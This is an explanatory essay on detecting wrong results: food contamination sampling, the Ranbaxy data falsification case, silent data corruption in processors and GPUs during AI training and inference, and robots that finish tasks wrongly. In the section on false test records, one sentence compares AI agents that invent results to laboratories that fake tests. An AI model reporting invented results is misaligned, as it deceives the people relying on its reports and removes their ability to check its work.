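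*Environmental monitoring* means sampling a plant's air, surfaces and drains for microbes. It can reveal a persistent source between contaminated batches, though results usually take days because the laboratory has to grow the organism first. Whitworth describes an investigation in the East of England that shows the value of this sampling, although it began only after people fell ill. In June 2026, doctors identified *Listeria* infections in two premature babies born 13 days apart at the same hospital. Genome sequencing suggested a common source, and interviews led investigators to a vegetarian food business. In nine rounds of sampling, they found the outbreak strain in several foods, including hummus, and in a kitchen drainage vent pipe. The chickpeas and lemon juice tested negative, so testing those ingredients would not have prevented the infections. After the business closed, cleaned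 the kitchen and modified the pipe, further samples were negative.

### What makers can learn after release

Drug makers keep *retained samples* from each batch. US rules generally require enough material to repeat the tests twice, stored until a year after the expiry date. These samples give no warning by themselves, but after someone discovers a new hazard, testing them can help show when it began, as with the 65 batches of oil. A stable toxin such as cereulide can still be measurable years later, while living bacteria may have died on the shelf. The samples are also small, so a negative result has the same sampling problem as a release test.

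*Batch tracing* determines how many products a company can recall once it knows about a contaminant, though it doesn't detect contaminants either. Each business records where it bought its ingredients and sold its products, and investigators follow these records from one company to the next. If one record is missing, some of the products stay on the shelves. In January and February 2026, Belgian scientists tested 74 samples of formula for cereulide and found it in nine, including one from a batch that nobody had recalled.

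Unlike the product tests, disease surveillance needs no list of contaminants. It can detect anything that makes people ill, but only after they are ill and only if the illness stands out. In England, two *Listeria* cases were enough for detection because the infection is rare in newborns and sequencing could link the strains. Investigators learned much less about cereulide from hundreds of vomiting infants, and the cancers that NDMA might cause would appear years later among thousands of others. Surveillance is therefore weakest for contaminants that cause common symptoms or slow harm, and unexplained peaks on a chart matter most for those contaminants.

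### When the test record is false

All these checks depend on records of tests that really happened. A laboratory can repeat a failed test until it passes and report only the last result, or write down a result without doing the test. Either way, the finished report looks the same as an honest one. AI agents that invent results create the same problem.

The FDA documented such a case at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, alerted the agency in 2005. In 2009 the FDA stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one of the company's plants, citing evidence of falsified data. Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges in 2013, and the company agreed to pay a total of $500 million.

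Some of the charges concerned stability tests, in which a laboratory stores a drug and tests it every few months to see whether it keeps its strength and purity. According to the US Justice Department, Ranbaxy ran some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA. It also ran some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. A reader of the annual reports would have seen a normal series of results.

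Inspectors look for this by comparing the report with the original data, such as instrument files and balance printouts. FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity also describes *audit trails*, which are secure, time-stamped computer records of who created, changed or deleted data. An audit trail can show that an analyst ran a sample three times and reported one result, or that six months of tests took place in one afternoon. It helps only if someone reviews it, and an inspector may not visit for years. It also cannot show whether the analyst put the right sample in the machine. If the vial came from a batch already known to be clean, genuine instrument data will support a false conclusion about the batch that was supposed to be tested.

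## Processors that return wrong results

Software assumes that the processor does arithmetic correctly. Operators of large data centres have found that roughly one processor in a thousand sometimes miscalculates and keeps running. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*, meaning a wrong result that hardware produces or stores without reporting an error.

### How a chip gets one calculation wrong

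A modern processor contains several cores, each of which can run its own program. During every tick of a core's clock, electrical signals pass through a block of transistors, and storage cells at the far end record the outcome as ones and zeros. A manufacturing flaw can leave one wire with too much resistance, which delays its signal. The core still works correctly if the signal arrives before the tick ends, but if it arrives later, the cell may record the old bit instead of the new one, and the core passes on a wrong number.

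Whether the signal is late depends on the conditions. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, their speed varies with temperature, and a faster clock leaves them less time. The data matter too, because a signal can be late only if its bit changes from one tick to the next. Only instructions that use the bad wire are at risk, so a core could add correctly for years and still multiply certain pairs of numbers incorrectly when the chip is warm.

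Chip makers test for such defects, but *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) explains that they often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical. Several minutes is too short to try every combination of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Some chips also pass the tests but degrade early in their working life. Google returned a selection of its faulty chips to the vendors, and 29% failed tests they had passed before. The vendors could not reproduce any fault in another 36%, partly because they could not run Google's full workloads.

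In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 27 faulty processors from Alibaba's cloud in detail. About half had a single defective core. In the others every core was defective, but some cores failed far more often than others. When a calculation with decimals went wrong, the flipped bit was usually in the part of the number that holds its finer digits, so the error could be small enough to pass a check for implausible values.

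Servers protect their memory with error-correcting codes. When a processor stores a number, the hardware adds check bits calculated from it, and a later mismatch reveals that a stored bit has changed. But the code protects a number only after the core has produced it, so if a core calculates that 2 + 2 is 5, the hardware stores 5 with matching check bits and detects no error. Silent errors arise in parts of a circuit that have no logic to check its operation, according to *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022). Designers could add that logic by duplicating a circuit and comparing the two outputs, but this more than doubles the circuit's area and energy use.

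### Missing rows at Meta

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Meta, follows one wrong calculation through to a damaged database. Meta kept some files in compressed form and decompressed them when an application needed the data. The fault spread in four steps:

1. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size. On one machine, this calculation sometimes returned zero for a file that was not empty.
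2. The software treated the file as empty and skipped the decompression.
3. The file's contents never reached the output database.
4. The application that read the database found rows missing.

Zero is a valid file size, and skipping an empty file is correct behaviour, so none of these steps reported an error. The engineers eventually traced the fault to core 59 of one processor, which returned 0 when calculating the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³. The correct result is 156. The paper warns that such problems can take months to debug. An engineer investigating missing rows would naturally suspect the database or the decompression software first, but both had worked correctly on the number they received.

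Google described similar faults in the same year and called the unreliable cores "mercurial". The company's servers began to produce wrong results after an innocuous code change, according to kevins981's summary *#18 Cores that don't count* (2021). The new code used certain instructions more often, and a small number of machines executed them incorrectly. The defects may have existed for some time before the software used the affected circuits heavily.

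### A year spent on one instruction

The data-security company Rubrik needed more than a year to find a fault of this kind, as it recounts in *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026). From about April 2024, a small percentage of its encrypted keys and data would not decrypt. The encryption method scrambles the data and calculates a 16-byte tag from the scrambled result. During decryption, the software recalculates the tag and stops if the two tags differ. Rubrik's engineers audited their code line by line and found several bugs, but none that explained the failures.

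They then added a check to the live system that decrypted each key immediately after encrypting it. This check uses an *invariant*, a relation that must hold among correct results, so a violation proves an error even when the right answer is unknown. About two months later the check failed, before the key had reached storage. The logs showed that all the failures in any given period came from the same machine. The cloud provider twice retired the suspect machine before anyone could examine it. In mid-2025 the engineers found one still running.

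On that machine, encryption failed in software written in two languages, but only when the software used the processor's special encryption instructions. The engineers then wrote a short program that repeatedly called one instruction, PCLMULQDQ, which multiplies without carrying digits. In one logged failure, one bit of the 128-bit answer was wrong after 19.7 million repetitions. Standard stress tests had missed the fault because they do not use this instruction in the way needed to trigger it. Microsoft Azure, the cloud provider, could not find a definite cause.

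The encrypted data was intact, because only the tag calculation used the faulty instruction. Rubrik recovered the data by ignoring the tags and checking the contents against separately stored checksums. It credits the tag with exposing the fault, but this was partly luck. If the core had miscalculated a bank balance before encrypting it, the tag would have matched the wrong balance.

### How many processors are faulty

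The companies' published rates do not all count the same thing. Wang and colleagues quote the 2021 figures from Meta and Google, and Meta (2025) gives a newer rate that reflects the denser silicon of AI accelerators.

| Source | What the company counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2021 | Processors caught corrupting data | Hundreds in hundreds of thousands of machines |
| Google, 2021 | Unreliable cores | A few per several thousand machines |
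| Wang and colleagues | Processors that failed Alibaba's tests and that the manufacturer confirmed as faulty | 1 in 2,770 |
| Meta, 2025 | Devices with silent faults | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Mitra and colleagues | Google's chips that corrupted data in extensive tests after replacement | About 1 in 1,000 |

Alibaba's lower rate may reflect a narrower search. The company tested more than a million processors over 32 months with 633 test programs from the manufacturer, and also found corruption that these programs could not detect. Google started from chips that vendors had replaced for manufacturing defects, about 5,000 per million, and tested some of them at length. The industry expects 100 to 500 defective chips per million.

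Rates also vary widely with chip design, from 318 to 1,857 per million across Google's platforms and from 8 to 929 per million at Alibaba. Neither company found that newer designs were reliably better. Mitra and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because nobody knows how thorough the tests are.

A faulty processor still produces mostly correct results. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. If 1,000 processors in a fleet of a million failed at this rate, they would produce about 20 wrong results a day. The total could be much higher, because some faulty processors fail far more often than the median.

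### Testing processors in service

Meta (2022) compares two kinds of test that the company uses to find these chips. *Fleetscanner* tests machines that are already out of service, for instance during a reboot, an upgrade or a repair. Its first 68 million tests took about 4 billion seconds, or roughly a minute each. *Ripple* runs tests of a few hundred milliseconds alongside a machine's normal work and compares the results with known answers. It can therefore test much more often, but it must avoid slowing that work down.

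Both methods could detect 70% of the faulty processors that they found between them. Ripple took about 15 days to find these, and Fleetscanner took about six months. Only Fleetscanner's longer tests found another 23%, and only Ripple's tests found the remaining 7%. These percentages exclude faulty processors that both methods missed, so they do not measure the share of all faulty processors that Meta catches.

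In 2022, Meta's Fleetscanner tested each machine about once every 180 days. If a fault starts at a random moment and the next test always catches it, it goes undetected for an average of 90 days. By 2025 Meta had shortened the interval to 45 to 60 days, which cuts the average to 22 to 30 days.

The assumption that the next test always catches the fault is optimistic. At the median error rate that Google measured, a one-minute test would reveal an error only about once in 73,000 runs. Fleetscanner must therefore either find mostly chips that fail much more often than the median or strain the weak circuits much harder than Google's tests did.

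Repeating the same tests can also create false confidence. Mitra and colleagues describe many cases where a set of tests seemed comprehensive because it found fewer and fewer bad chips, but further testing then found many others. Google therefore screens its whole fleet again whenever a substantially better test becomes available.

### Clues from crashes

A defective core that corrupts data often crashes programs too, and those crashes leave records. Meta's *Hardware Sentinel* looks for machines where application exceptions (the processor's reports that a program has attempted something impossible) cluster on one core. It takes no time away from normal work and doesn't need a list of instructions to test. Meta reports that it outperforms testing-based methods by 41%.

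Google applies a similar rule to crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. For example, it may suspect a core if at least 80% of a machine's kernel crashes occur there, with at least five crashes in 30 days across at least three different functions. Crashes in different functions on one core suggest a hardware defect, because a software bug would tend to crash the same function on any core. Further tests confirmed that more than 70% of the suspected cores corrupted data. Fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained uncertain.

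For one widely used Google platform, Mitra and colleagues report which method found each defective machine, including those that only crashed:

| Method | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| A few days of tests after installation, before any real work | 12% |
| Later tests, during idle time or repairs | 29% |
| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into users' software | 10% |

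Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed, so the table doesn't rank the methods. It does show that 59% of the defective machines passed every test. Alibaba's higher detection rate isn't directly comparable, because it covers only faulty processors that the company's tests could detect. Alibaba found 90% of these before they went into service, but its count excludes any processor that only an analysis of crashes would expose.

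Crash analysis can miss faulty cores. A core that gets only the last digits of a decimal wrong may never cause a crash, which would leave no record to analyse.

### Running each instruction twice

Most of these tests need an oracle, usually an answer calculated in advance on a healthy machine. This rules out most real programs, because their output may depend on timing or network traffic. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns ordinary programs into tests by making the processor repeat individual instructions. After an instruction that multiplies *a* by *b*, for example, the tool inserts a second multiplication of the same numbers and compares the two products. If they differ, at least one must be wrong.

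Repeating a multiplication can expose a broken multiplier if the two results differ. The researchers call an error *consistent* if an instruction always gives the same wrong output for the same inputs, and *inconsistent* if the output can change. They argue that consistent errors are easier for manufacturers to catch, since a test with the right inputs will reveal them at any time. The defects that reach data centres should therefore tend to be inconsistent. A second multiplication can give a different result if the voltage or the contents of the core's internal storage have changed slightly, or if the core uses another copy of the circuit.

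In 24% of the errors that ITHICA detected on a group of confirmed-defective servers, the two copies of the instruction gave different wrong answers. Rubrik's check probably also relied on the fault producing different wrong answers each time. Decryption recalculates the tag from the same data, so a consistent fault could have produced the same wrong tag twice and passed the check, unless encryption and decryption ran on different cores or multiplied in a different order.

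The researchers tried ITHICA on more than 3,000 servers that Google had withdrawn from service because it suspected they were faulty. They inserted ITHICA's checks into Google's test programs, which already compared their final outputs. ITHICA's checks exposed 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 that the original checks exposed. The original checks caught six servers that ITHICA missed, possibly because their errors were consistent or occurred in instructions that the tool cannot safely repeat. Ordinary data-centre programs, which have no checkable output, exposed another 11 servers once ITHICA had modified them.

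Google had already selected these servers by other means, so the 39% does not measure how many more faulty machines ITHICA would find in a whole fleet. Passing ITHICA's tests also does not prove that a server is healthy. Of 20 servers that had definitely failed earlier tests, six showed no error under either ITHICA or Google's original programs, although the researchers allowed more than 2,000 hours of testing per server.

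ITHICA also helps explain why these faults are hard to reproduce. An instruction that failed in one place in a program usually worked correctly almost everywhere else. When the researchers ran the failing instructions alone in a loop for 100 hours, with the inputs that had produced errors before, only one server failed again. Rubrik was therefore lucky that a program calling one instruction could trigger its fault.

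Wang and colleagues linked failures to how often a program uses the vulnerable instruction, which fits Google's experience in 2021. But in 13 of 22 cases that Vavelidou and colleagues later examined, the program that exposed the fault was not the one that used the failing instruction most. The instructions that ran just before it seemed to matter more. Heavy use may still help expose a fault by giving it more chances to appear, but a test that only repeats one instruction quickly can miss the fault.

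Checking every arithmetic instruction made the programs take 2.2 times as long on average. Comparing results only at every eighth instruction reduced this to about 1.6 times and still caught every server in the confirmed-defective group that had failed more than once. That slowdown is acceptable for a machine under test but large for one that serves customers.

### Checking results while the program runs

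All these methods look for bad processors, which may have been corrupting customers' data for months by the time they are found. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a program's results while the program runs.

Orthrus relies on the fact that in many cloud applications, only a small part of the code changes the data. Most of the code in a database, for example, handles connections and passes requests along. Orthrus uses checksums to protect data as it passes through this code. When code does change the data, Orthrus records the inputs of each operation, repeats the operation on another core and compares the results. If they differ, it stops the application, so the failure is no longer silent. Programmers have to mark which operations handle data, and the compiler does most of the rest.

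Orthrus slows applications by 2% to 6%. It needs spare cores to repeat the operations, and when too few cores are available, it checks only a sample. It detected 87% of data corruptions with one core set aside for checking, 91% with two, and 96% with four. A check finished about 40 microseconds after the original operation, compared with weeks or months for Fleetscanner.

However, the researchers produced these errors artificially, by altering instructions to imitate faults from earlier studies. Real defects may be harder to catch. When Orthrus cannot check every operation, it gives lower priority to those that have recently passed several checks, on the assumption that they will keep working. ITHICA's results cast some doubt on this assumption, because an instruction can work in one context and fail in another. Orthrus can also miss an error that makes the program call the wrong operation,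 such as reading a record instead of adding one, because the second core would correctly repeat the wrong operation.

Running a complete second copy of the application on another server would catch more of these errors, but it more than doubles the processor time and memory. Liu and colleagues found that Orthrus ran 1.9 times as fast as this replication. Comparing two processors after every clock cycle is stricter, but it slows a program about fiftyfold and needs special hardware.

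Doubling a fleet of a million machines to guard against about a thousand bad ones is hard to justify for most work, though it may be worth the cost for a bank's account balances. Mitra and colleagues suggest checking only part of the time, since a defective chip will eventually err again. This takes much less computing, but it can be very slow to find a bad chip. Checking 1% of the running time would take nearly 14 years on average to catch a chip that errs at Google's median rate.

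## Hardware errors in training and running AI models

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same arithmetic on many numbers in parallel. These chips can miscalculate silently, as ordinary processors can. During training, every chip uses the others' results at every step, so one chip's error spreads to the others.

### How one chip's error spreads

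A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. Often, each chip holds a copy of the weights and works on different examples. In the *forward pass*, the chip computes the model's predictions and the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong they are. In the *backward pass*, it computes the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The chips then average their gradients and use the result to update their copies. If 999 chips compute a gradient of 0.01 for some weight and a faulty one computes 1,000, all 1,000 chips update that weight using an average of about 1.01, which is a hundred times too large.

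The copies of the weights still match after such an update. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that comparing the copies therefore misses an error that arose before the averaging.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues give the best count of how often silent corruption occurs in training in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026). They monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google estimated a similar rate for its Gemini models, one incident every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. But only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so a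 count of interruptions probably leaves out most of the errors.

### Errors that halt a run and errors that bend it

A computer stores a decimal number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a string of digits. If a fault flips a high bit of the exponent, the value can become so large that later calculations produce infinity or "not a number" (NaN). Almost any arithmetic on NaN gives NaN again, so it spreads through the averaged gradient to every chip and the run halts. Meta warns that engineers may struggle to trace the NaN to a few calculations on one chip, but they know something is wrong and can go back to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights.

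An error that stays within the normal range of values triggers none of this. The chips exchange the wrong gradient as if it were right, and training appears to progress, but the model doesn't really improve. According to Meta, the effects can take weeks or months to show.

The same defect can cause both kinds of error. Lei and colleagues repeated one calculation 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The right answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, and the wrong answers were infinity, a large number with the wrong sign, or a number close to zero.

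A common safeguard can even turn a loud error into a silent one. Most training programs use *gradient clipping*, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit:

clipped gradient = gradient × limit / size

If a fault makes the gradient's computed size infinite, the multiplier used to scale the gradient becomes zero. Altenbernd and colleagues observed that the program then discards the entire gradient for that step and updates the weights using only its running average of past gradients. In a large run, this would throw away the work of thousands of healthy chips without any error message.

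### Training on real faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of real defects using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, fixing the order of every instruction. With the order fixed, healthy machines produced identical results, down to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from a hardware error.

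The researchers first looked at single computations. After each block of calculations, they replaced the faulty machine's results with those from a healthy machine so errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in this test, often in bursts. In one type of calculation, the worst machine computed 2.9% of the values incorrectly on average, while several others computed fewer than one in 100 million incorrectly. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

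Next they let errors build up within a single training step and restored the correct weights afterwards. The correct values mostly outweighed the errors. Even in the worst case, the error in the gradient was only 5.1% of the gradient's size.

Ma and colleagues finally let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps. The loss curves nearly matched those of the healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily away from theirs. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors far more often than others. One machine made no error until step 450, and its weights then diverged quickly. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the two paths then keep separating even without further errors. If so, even a rare error can change the final weights considerably.

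A model whose training takes a different path is not necessarily less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines were as accurate as those from healthy machines. On one reading test, all but one of the models from faulty machines disagreed with the model from a healthy machine on at most 6.2% of the answers, compared with the 6.7% that changed when the training data was shuffled differently on a healthy machine.

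The exception was a machine whose models scored zero on two of the six tests. On the reading test, its loss spiked near the end of training. Other machines had similar spikes earlier in the run and recovered, so the timing of the spike may explain the difference.

These experiments could overstate the harm, because each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, which in a real training run would be one among thousands. They could also understate it, because frequent checking kept the chips less busy, which seems to have reduced the number of errors, and because real runs last far longer than 2,500 steps.

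Experience at ByteDance confirms that the training loss is a poor indicator of silent errors. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs that engineers started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Six had loss spikes, at different steps, and the engineers eventually took the affected machines offline. In another test, the first wrong value appeared long before the loss changed. Changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) likewise finds that overall measures such as the loss are too noisy to explain why two runs diverge.

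### Where an error does lasting damage

Real faults occur wherever the hardware is defective, so *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated faults to compare different parts of a model. Its main finding concerns *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. For every word, the model computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares a word's query with the keys of other words to get scores, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions.

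The researchers trained two small models with about 130 million weights each. In 1% of the training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers from the output of one component and flipped four random bits in each. They repeated this for each of the main components, in both the forward and the backward pass. They measured the largest rise in the loss during the run and the rise that remained at the end, and compared both with the variation among fault-free runs.

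In the forward pass, errors in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Errors in values caused a large initial jump that faded as training continued. This pattern held across different layers, fault frequencies and numbers of corrupted values. Much of it is explained by how attention converts queries and keys into shares. However wrong a query is, the shares still add up to 1, so nothing downstream becomes unusually large. The model attends to the wrong words and learns from the result. Monitoring the loss would therefore tend to catch the errors with the least lasting effect.

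In the backward pass, where an error occurred mattered much less than which bit it flipped. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0. Changing one of these bits to 1 can enlarge the gradient enormously, while changing a 1 to 0 shrinks the gradient, which does little harm.

Xia and colleagues built three protections on these findings:

- **Repeating queries and keys.** The chip computes them twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
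- **Comparing signal growth.** At four layers, the program measures how much the signal grows on each chip and compares this with the median of the other chips.
- **Rescaling gradients.** The program multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. The update stays the same, but in between, more of the exponent bits are 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

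If either comparison finds a problem, the program discards the step's gradients and repeats the step. Rescaling detects nothing and only makes errors milder.

The researchers tested the protections on two larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained from scratch on six GPUs. The protections slowed training by 1.65% and 6.76% respectively. For the Llama model, the final loss rose by these amounts:

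| Protection | 10 corrupted numbers per fault | 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | Training diverged |
| Repeating queries and keys only | 0.0169 | 0.0903 |
| Comparing signal growth only | 0.0144 | 0.0902 |
| Rescaling gradients only | 0.0003 | Values became infinite |
| All three | Under 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

Together the protections worked very well, but the table shows that repeating the query and key calculations did almost nothing by itself against small faults, while rescaling removed 98% of the damage. Since rescaling protects only the backward pass, most of the damage from small faults must have occurred in that pass. Large faults required all the protections combined.

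The comparison of signal growth also missed many small faults. In a separate test, it caught 17 of 48 on the Llama model and 7 of 48 on the Qwen model. But it raised no false alarms in 200 clean steps on either model.

Both models are tiny by current standards, and the faults were artificial. Each simulated fault lasted for a single calculation and never affected the repeated step. By contrast, all the real incidents that Lei and colleagues detected came from permanent defects that recurred on the same GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that most earlier studies also focused on temporary faults, and that the cumulative effect of permanent ones on training is largely unexplored. Zheng and colleagues found that some GPUs failed in only one replay in 100 million, while others failed every time. As with ITHICA, repeating a calculation on the same chip can miss an error that occurs the same way each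 time.

### Recomputing harmful updates

Altenbernd and colleagues chose not to check individual calculations. Their detector looks at the update to the weights, on the reasoning that an error which never produces an unusual update is probably harmless. At each step it computes the typical size of the update in each group of weights and takes the largest, *R*. It raises an alarm if *R* has changed by more than

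*μ* / (*α* × √Δ*G*)

since the previous step. Here *μ* is the average change early in training, *α* sets the sensitivity, and Δ*G* is any increase in the size of the gradient. With their setting of *α* = 0.05 and an increase of 1, *R* must change by 20 times the average to trigger an alarm. If the gradient jumps by 100, twice the average is enough. After an alarm, the program recomputes the step.

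The researchers tested this on a single GPU with models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, flipping bits in the inputs of its matrix-multiplication instructions. Faults raised the smallest model's loss after 10,000 steps from 3.50 to 3.61, and recomputation brought it back to 3.50. The larger models recovered just as fully. Without recomputation, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by roughly 1%. As in *TrainSDC*, however, the repeated step was always free of faults.

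Xia and colleagues tested the same method and got weaker results. On the Llama model it removed about 37% of the damage from small faults and slowed training by 12%. They were testing a rival method and may not have tuned it well, which could explain the slowdown. The weakness against small faults is less surprising, because the detector responds to sudden changes and many small errors produce none.

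The two teams also disagree about the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults there had little effect on later learning, perhaps because they corrupted far fewer numbers at a time. But some of their faults drove the attention scores as high as 10²⁰ before they were converted into shares. Monitoring the scores at that point might catch some of the query and key errors that are hard to see later.

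### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Both training and running a model consist largely of matrix multiplication, and a simple invariant can check it. If *C* = *AB*, the entry of *C* in row *i* and column *j* is the sum of *A*ᵢₗ*B*ₗⱼ over all *l*. Adding up column *j* of *C* and changing the order of the sums gives:

Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σₗ *A*ᵢₗ*B*ₗⱼ = Σₗ (Σᵢ *A*ᵢₗ) *B*ₗⱼ

The bracket contains the column sums of *A*. The column sums of *C* must therefore equal the column sums of *A* multiplied by *B*.

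Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its column sums are 62 and 72. Multiplying the column sums of *A*, which are 4 and 6, by *B* gives the same numbers, since 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. Suppose a fault flips one bit and turns the 50 into 58. The second column of *C* then adds up to 80 instead of 72, which exposes the error. The same test on rows gives 101 instead of 93 for the second row, so the wrong entry is in the second row and second column, and it is 8 too large.

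Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes 4,096³ multiplications, and checking the columns takes only 4,096² more, plus some additions. The check can miss errors that cancel within a column, and it cannot detect errors that were already in *A* or *B*.

Rounding makes the test harder in practice. Many training programs use a compact number format called bfloat16, which between 32 and 64 can store only multiples of 0.25. A result of 50.3 becomes 50.25. In a column of 4,096 such entries, these small differences typically add up to about 5 even on a healthy chip, so an entry that is 8 too large barely stands out. The test therefore needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues used a standard one:

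tolerance = *k* × *u* × size of *A* × size of *B*

Here *k* is the number of products summed in each entry of *C*, and *u* is the relative precision of the number format. The theory behind the formula requires *k* × *u* to be at most 0.01. When *k* is 4,096, *k* × *u* is about 0.0005 in the more precise float32 format but 32 in bfloat16. The test therefore raised false alarms on healthy machines in bfloat16. In float32, it raised frequent alarms on only one of the 15 faulty machines. The errors it missed may have been smaller than the tolerance or may have occurred outside matrix multiplication.

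Modern GPUs multiply numbers in bfloat16 but add the products in float32, and round only the final result. Lei and colleagues made the test useful again by computing the checksum before that rounding, which removes most of the noise. In their tests, a checksum computed after rounding was as reliable only for errors roughly 10,000 times larger. When their system, AEGIS, finds a mismatch, it saves the relevant inputs, repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports an error only if the two results are not bit-for-bit identical.

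Checksums and related warnings caught only six of the 18 incidents. AEGIS found the other 12 by comparing results that training already computes twice. To save memory, many programs discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. The two versions should match exactly, so the comparison needs no tolerance threshold. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, partly because it ran the checksums on only a sample of the calculations. Over ten training runs on each of eight machines with known faults, it caught all eight, while the vendor's diagnostic tests caught two.

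AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. Zheng and colleagues use a broader method to find faulty chips. They split the cluster into halves, replay the same training data on both and look for the first difference. This has identified 40 defective GPUs, but the search starts only after something has visibly gone wrong.

### Errors while a model answers questions

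Once a finished model is in service, its weights no longer change, so a miscalculation cannot spread through later training, but it can still change an answer. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, giving each candidate a score. Suppose it is choosing the next number in a sentence about a dose in milligrams, and gives "5" a score of 4.0 and "50" a score of 3.8. An error that adds 0.3 to the second score makes "50" the top choice. The model then continues from "50", and the sentence still reads well. Language models also make such mistakes on working hardware, so a reader has no reason to suspect the chip.

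According to Meta, one persistent fault can affect thousands of users and can bypass policies on privacy or integrity. Automatic detectors can catch large deviations, but tracing small ones can occupy hundreds of engineers and take the machines out of service. Meta gives no rate for these errors, and ByteDance's rate counts incidents during training rather than wrong answers.

In a 2025 study summarised by Altenbernd and colleagues, Sun and colleagues flipped random bits while language models were producing answers. These errors significantly reduced the quality of the output across different model designs, and larger models were no more resilient. This suggests that the many correct calculations in a large model do not reliably make up for a wrong one.

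Several of the checks used in training are unavailable when running a model. There is no loss to monitor, because nobody has supplied the right answer, and no backward pass to repeat the earlier calculations. Meta describes recording the normal range of each artificial neuron's outputs and checking for values outside it, though the overhead limits this to a sample of the traffic. This method would also miss a wrong value within the normal range, as in the example of the dose.

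The matrix checksum suits this setting better. Because the weights are fixed, an operator can add up the rows of each weight matrix once, while the weights are known to be good, and reuse the sums for every question. The test would also detect a weight that had changed in memory, if the change exceeded the tolerance. Such changes can happen. Lei and colleagues traced one of their incidents to a flipped bit that the memory's error-correcting code had missed.

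An operator can check whether a wrong answer came from the hardware by running the same question on a healthy chip. Both runs must use the same random choices and add numbers in the same order, because Zheng and colleagues found that a different order alone can change the results. If the internal values differ between the runs, the hardware is at fault. If they match, the chip probably worked correctly and the mistake came from the model. A match does not show that an answer is true, because a healthy chip will reproduce the model's mistakes exactly.

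## Robots and automated laboratories that finish the job wrongly

Engineers can't repeat a robot's work as exactly as they can rerun a suspect calculation on a non-faulty chip. By the time someone doubts the work, the part is already inside the product or the chemicals have reacted.

A robot stops when a jammed gripper overloads its motor or a lost connection cuts off its commands, but other faults let it finish the job wrongly. If a camera slips 2 millimetres in its mount, the robot may place every part 2 millimetres off. A distance sensor can drift as it warms up, a gripper can pick up the wrong bolt, and a pipette can carry a trace of one sample into the next. In each case, the robot still completes its commands and its log looks normal. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit laboratory failures, which halt the work, from implicit ones, such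 as calibration drift and contamination, which build up over many runs.

The log is a poor check because it records commands. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, distinguish between the conditions a system commands, achieves and observes. If a pipetting robot is commanded to dispense 50 microlitres but an air bubble in the tip reduces the amount to 40, the log still records 50, while the instrument measures the result of using 40. According to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, laboratory robots usually work without checking the outcome of each action, although handling errors can be fairly common.

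### The residual test for sensors

A mobile robot usually estimates its position with a *Kalman filter*, which repeats three steps:

1. It predicts the next sensor reading from the last position estimate and the commanded movement.
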